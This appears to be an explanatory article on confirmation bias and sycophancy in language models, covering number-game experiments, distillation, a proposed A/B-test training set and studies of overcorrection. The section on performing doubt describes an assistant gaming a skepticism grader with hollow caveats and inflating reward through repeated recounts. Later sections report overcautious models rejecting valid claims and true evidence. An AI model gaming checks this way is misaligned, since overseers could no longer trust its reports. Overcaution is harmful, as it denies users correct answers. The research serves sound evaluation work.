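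In one example for models, the starting triple is 12, −36, −36 and the hidden rule is that all three numbers are even. The model guesses that the second and third numbers must be equal. It tests 2, 4, 4 and 4, 6, 6, gets "yes" for both and keeps its guess. Testing 2, 4, 6 would have proved the guess wrong, because the answer would have been "yes" where the guess predicts "no".

Each game had 45 rounds, in which the model stated a guess and then tested a triple. The starting triple always fitted at least four simple rules, so the model couldn't identify the right one without further tests. Jhaveri and colleagues measured confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for one's current belief, by

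contrary-test ratio = tests that break the current guess / tests that fit it

A ratio of 0.25 means that one test in five didn't fit the guess. A test that fits the guess can also refute it, but only if the hidden rule excludes something the guess allows. For example, if the model guesses "increasing numbers" and the rule is "increasing even numbers", testing 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake. The ratio is a reasonable measure of bias in this game because most of the hidden rules are broad.

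### Prompts borrowed from human studies

The researchers tried two prompts based on studies of people. The opposites prompt tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. The two-rule prompt labels triples "DAX" if they fit the hidden rule and "MED" if they don't, and asks the model to find the rule for each. A triple that breaks the original rule is then an example of MED, whose rule the model is also trying to find.

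They counted 11 models, although three of these were Qwen3 models that they ran both with and without thinking mode (written reasoning). The table averages results over 80 games per model and prompt.

| Models | Prompt | Rules found | Contrary-test ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with thinking | Standard | 42% | 0.30 |
| Six with thinking | Opposites | 55% | 0.46 |
| Six with thinking | Two-rule | 57% | 0.65 |
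| Five without thinking | Standard | 19% | 0.44 |
| Five without thinking | Opposites | 25% | 0.50 |
| Five without thinking | Two-rule | 13% | 0.46 |

The paper's main result, a rise in success from 42% to 56%, is the average effect of the two prompts on the six models with thinking. Without thinking, models did slightly better with the opposites prompt and worse with the two-rule prompt.

Thinking mode itself raised the models' success but did not make them less biased. Turning it on increased the share of rules found from 6% to 21% for the smallest Qwen3 model, from 23% to 34% for the middle one and from 33% to 41% for the largest. But the models tested their own guesses less severely, and their contrary-test ratios fell from 0.35 to 0.15, from 0.72 to 0.19 and from 0.50 to 0.14, respectively.

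Across models and prompts, higher ratios generally went with more success. But a contrary test helps only if it distinguishes the guess from a plausible alternative, so a higher ratio doesn't guarantee a better result. In a shorter version of the game, the researchers gave three Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them all were equally likely. The opposites prompt raised the middle model's ratio from 0.87 to 1.91, but its success rate stayed at 79%.

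### Distilling the habit into the model

The prompts help only when someone includes them. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's output. The teacher, which could be an earlier copy of the student, played 1,600 games with the opposites prompt. The researchers then replaced that prompt in the game records with the standard one and trained the student to reproduce what the teacher had written before each test, including its reasoning. As in consistency training, the model learns to answer one prompt with the reply that another prompt produced.

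This produced 72,000 examples. They included games the teacher had lost but left out the turns where it stated the rule, because the aim was to teach the student how to test a guess, not which rules to expect.

The table shows the percentage of problems two Qwen3 models solved before and after each learned from its own prompted games. Neither model received the opposites prompt during these tests.

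| Task | 8B, before | 8B, after | 32B, before | 32B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game, new rules | 21 | 35 | 41 | 64 |
| Blicket test | 32 | 34 | 57 | 77 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 33 | 60 | 73 | 80 |
| Beyond AIME mathematics | 30 | 40 | 52 | 54 |

The Blicket test comes from research on how children learn about causes. A machine switches on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The model has to work out which objects are blickets and whether the machine needs all of them, any of them or exactly one. Training on the number game clearly helped the larger model, whose contrary-test ratio rose from 0.54 to 0.88. The smaller model's gain could easily be chance. Prompting the larger model directly still worked better, at 86%, than training it on the number game.

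The pattern reversed on the mathematics problems, where the smaller model's gains were unlikely to be due to chance but the larger model's could have been. The habit therefore transferred to both new tasks, but reliably in only one model on each.

In the mathematics test, the researchers also told the model when an answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. Huang and colleagues had found that models corrected themselves far better with this kind of information. Users usually can't provide it, and a user who hopes that a proof is sound may encourage the model to stop.

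In all of these tasks, the bias favors the model's own guess rather than a user's hope. The habit could still help the checkout team if the team's hope has led the model to guess that the new page won, because the model would then test that guess. But a model might test its guesses less carefully when the user welcomes them than when the user dislikes them. Nobody in the games hopes for a particular rule, so the results can't show whether this would happen.

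### An illustrative training set

A developer could train the habit on cases that include the user's hopes. The design below is an illustration, not a published method. In each case, the model receives the results of a checkout test and can count the purchases again from the raw log. The developer simulates the data and so knows the correct answer.

| Summary figures favor | Visitors per page | What the raw log shows | Correct conclusion |
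|---|---|---|---|
| New page | 5,000 | Figures are right | Inconclusive |
| New page | 50,000 | Figures are right | New page won |
| New page | 50,000 | Columns are swapped | Old page won |
| Old page | 5,000 | Figures are right | Inconclusive |
| Old page | 50,000 | Figures are right | Old page won |
| Old page | 50,000 | Columns are swapped | New page won |

Each case comes in three versions, for a total of 18 prompts. The team hopes for the new page in one version, hopes for the old page in another, and expresses no hope in the third. A model that always agrees with the team's hope is right on a third of the prompts that express a hope, and so is a model that always names the other page. A model that calls every test inconclusive, or one that trusts every summary, is also right a third of the time.

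*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes similarly balanced training data, which paired each trivia question with one user who had the right answer and another who had a wrong one, so that the model wouldn't learn to disagree with everyone.

The model earns 1 point for a correct conclusion and loses 0.05 for each recount. When the sample is large, half of the summaries in the table are wrong, so a recount is worth 0.5 points on average before that deduction. Real data would contain fewer errors, but recounting raises the expected score as long as more than 5% of the summaries are wrong. This is true whatever the team hopes, so a model that skips the recount when a summary matches the team's hopes loses points on average.

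To see whether the model checks both sides equally, the developer would calculate

checking gap = recount rate when the summary is welcome − recount rate when it is unwelcome

If the model recounts 40% of welcome summaries and 90% of unwelcome ones, the gap (welcome minus unwelcome) is −50 percentage points. The developer should use the gap to monitor training, not as part of the reward. A model that makes more mistakes after welcome news might need to check that news more often, and a reward for accuracy already encourages this.

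Six kinds of case would be far too few, since a model could learn to look only for swapped columns. The training set would need other faults and subjects, including proofs with missing steps and programs with bugs. The developer should also keep some kinds of fault out of training to test whether the habit transfers to them.

### Performing doubt without checking

Suppose the developer instead has a second model grade how skeptical each reply sounds. The assistant could earn a high grade by writing that it has considered the opposite and that the result might be due to chance, then giving the answer it was going to give anyway. This would take less work than recounting the log. Rewarding each check has a similar flaw, since the assistant could increase its reward by recounting the same column five times.

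Bhalla and Gligorić warn that models trained to do well on their benchmark might learn to always disagree or hedge. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models already write a lot of text that resembles checking but leaves the answer unchanged. Telling a model to consider the opposite doesn't rule this out, since the models that Howe and Carroll trained could reinterpret their instructions to support what they already preferred.

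The number game offers some protection against a model favoring its first answer, because the model can't control the result of a test, such as whether 2, 4, 6 fits the hidden rule. An assistant that considers the opposite without a log to open or a program to run can only write more text, and it may write whatever supports its first answer.

A developer can check whether a model is only performing doubt by changing the evidence. The warning that chance could explain the result should appear when each page had 5,000 visitors and disappear, or become much weaker, when each had 50,000. A warning that appears in the same words both times is useless to the team. The developer can also plant faults and see whether the model finds more of them after training or only adds more caveats, which would suggest it has learned to sound doubtful rather than to check.

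### Evidence of overcorrection

Training a model to resist users can also make it resist evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it answered incorrectly, it received a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model would keep its correct answers and change its wrong ones.

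The researchers then trained each model on pairs of better and worse replies. One version taught the models only to resist pressure, and another also taught them to accept evidence. The table shows the changes for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. Caving is the rate at which it abandoned correct answers, and updating is the rate at which it corrected wrong ones in response to the note.

| Questions | Pressure only: caving | Pressure only: updating | Both: caving | Both: updating |
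|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| Obscure facts | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| Claims to verify | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| Numerical problems | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

Training the model only to resist pressure reduced caving everywhere, but on claims and numerical problems it also made the model much less willing to accept evidence. Training it both to resist pressure and to accept evidence mostly fixed this for Llama 3.1, though the model caved more often on numerical problems. Across all four models, the combined training failed to improve at least one of the two skills in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset.

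Ma and colleagues suggest that this happens because the parts of the network that contribute most to caving to the user overlap substantially with those that contribute to updating on evidence, so suppressing one can weaken the other. If a team hopes its new page won, the model might keep calling the test inconclusive even after the team supplies ten times as much data.

Changing a model's activations can have a similar side effect. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) pushed the activations of Llama 3 8B away from agreement. On topics where the model had agreed with users on both sides, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, fell too, by 20%. A test that included only false statements would have missed the second drop, because the model already rejected nearly all of them.

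A more direct test is to give models correct suggestions. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) collected 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, then had the user tentatively suggest the right answer. The paper found that training models just to be skeptical can make them reject true information. Models trained with the paper's own method, which trains the reasoning process, accepted between 65% and 80% of the correct suggestions, depending on the model.

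Prompts can overcorrect too. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), a warning against sycophancy often made models less likely to abandon a correct answer for the user's wrong belief, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But the warning sometimes made them replace correct answers with uncertain ones, though less often when they reasoned before answering.

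Some models are too skeptical even without such a warning. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, Chang (2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected 60% of valid claims about simple associations. Chang links this to safety training, but the test doesn't compare the model before and after that training, so it can't establish the cause.

Chang scores how often a model accepts valid claims separately from how often it rejects invalid ones, which is also a good way to look for overcorrection. In an invented example, users hope that 200 claims are true, but only 100 are. A model affirms 95 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones, so it is right about 155 of the 200. After training, it affirms only 5 of the false claims but also only 55 of the true ones, so it is right about 150. It now looks much less sycophantic but is slightly less accurate.

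The trade-off between resisting pressure and accepting corrections may depend partly on how much a model can write. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that when a model can't finish its reasoning, suppressing caving also suppresses self-correction. With room to reason, caving and self-correction become separate effects, and self-correction is the larger one. A developer who trains on short answers could therefore mistake a problem caused by lack of space for an unavoidable trade-off.
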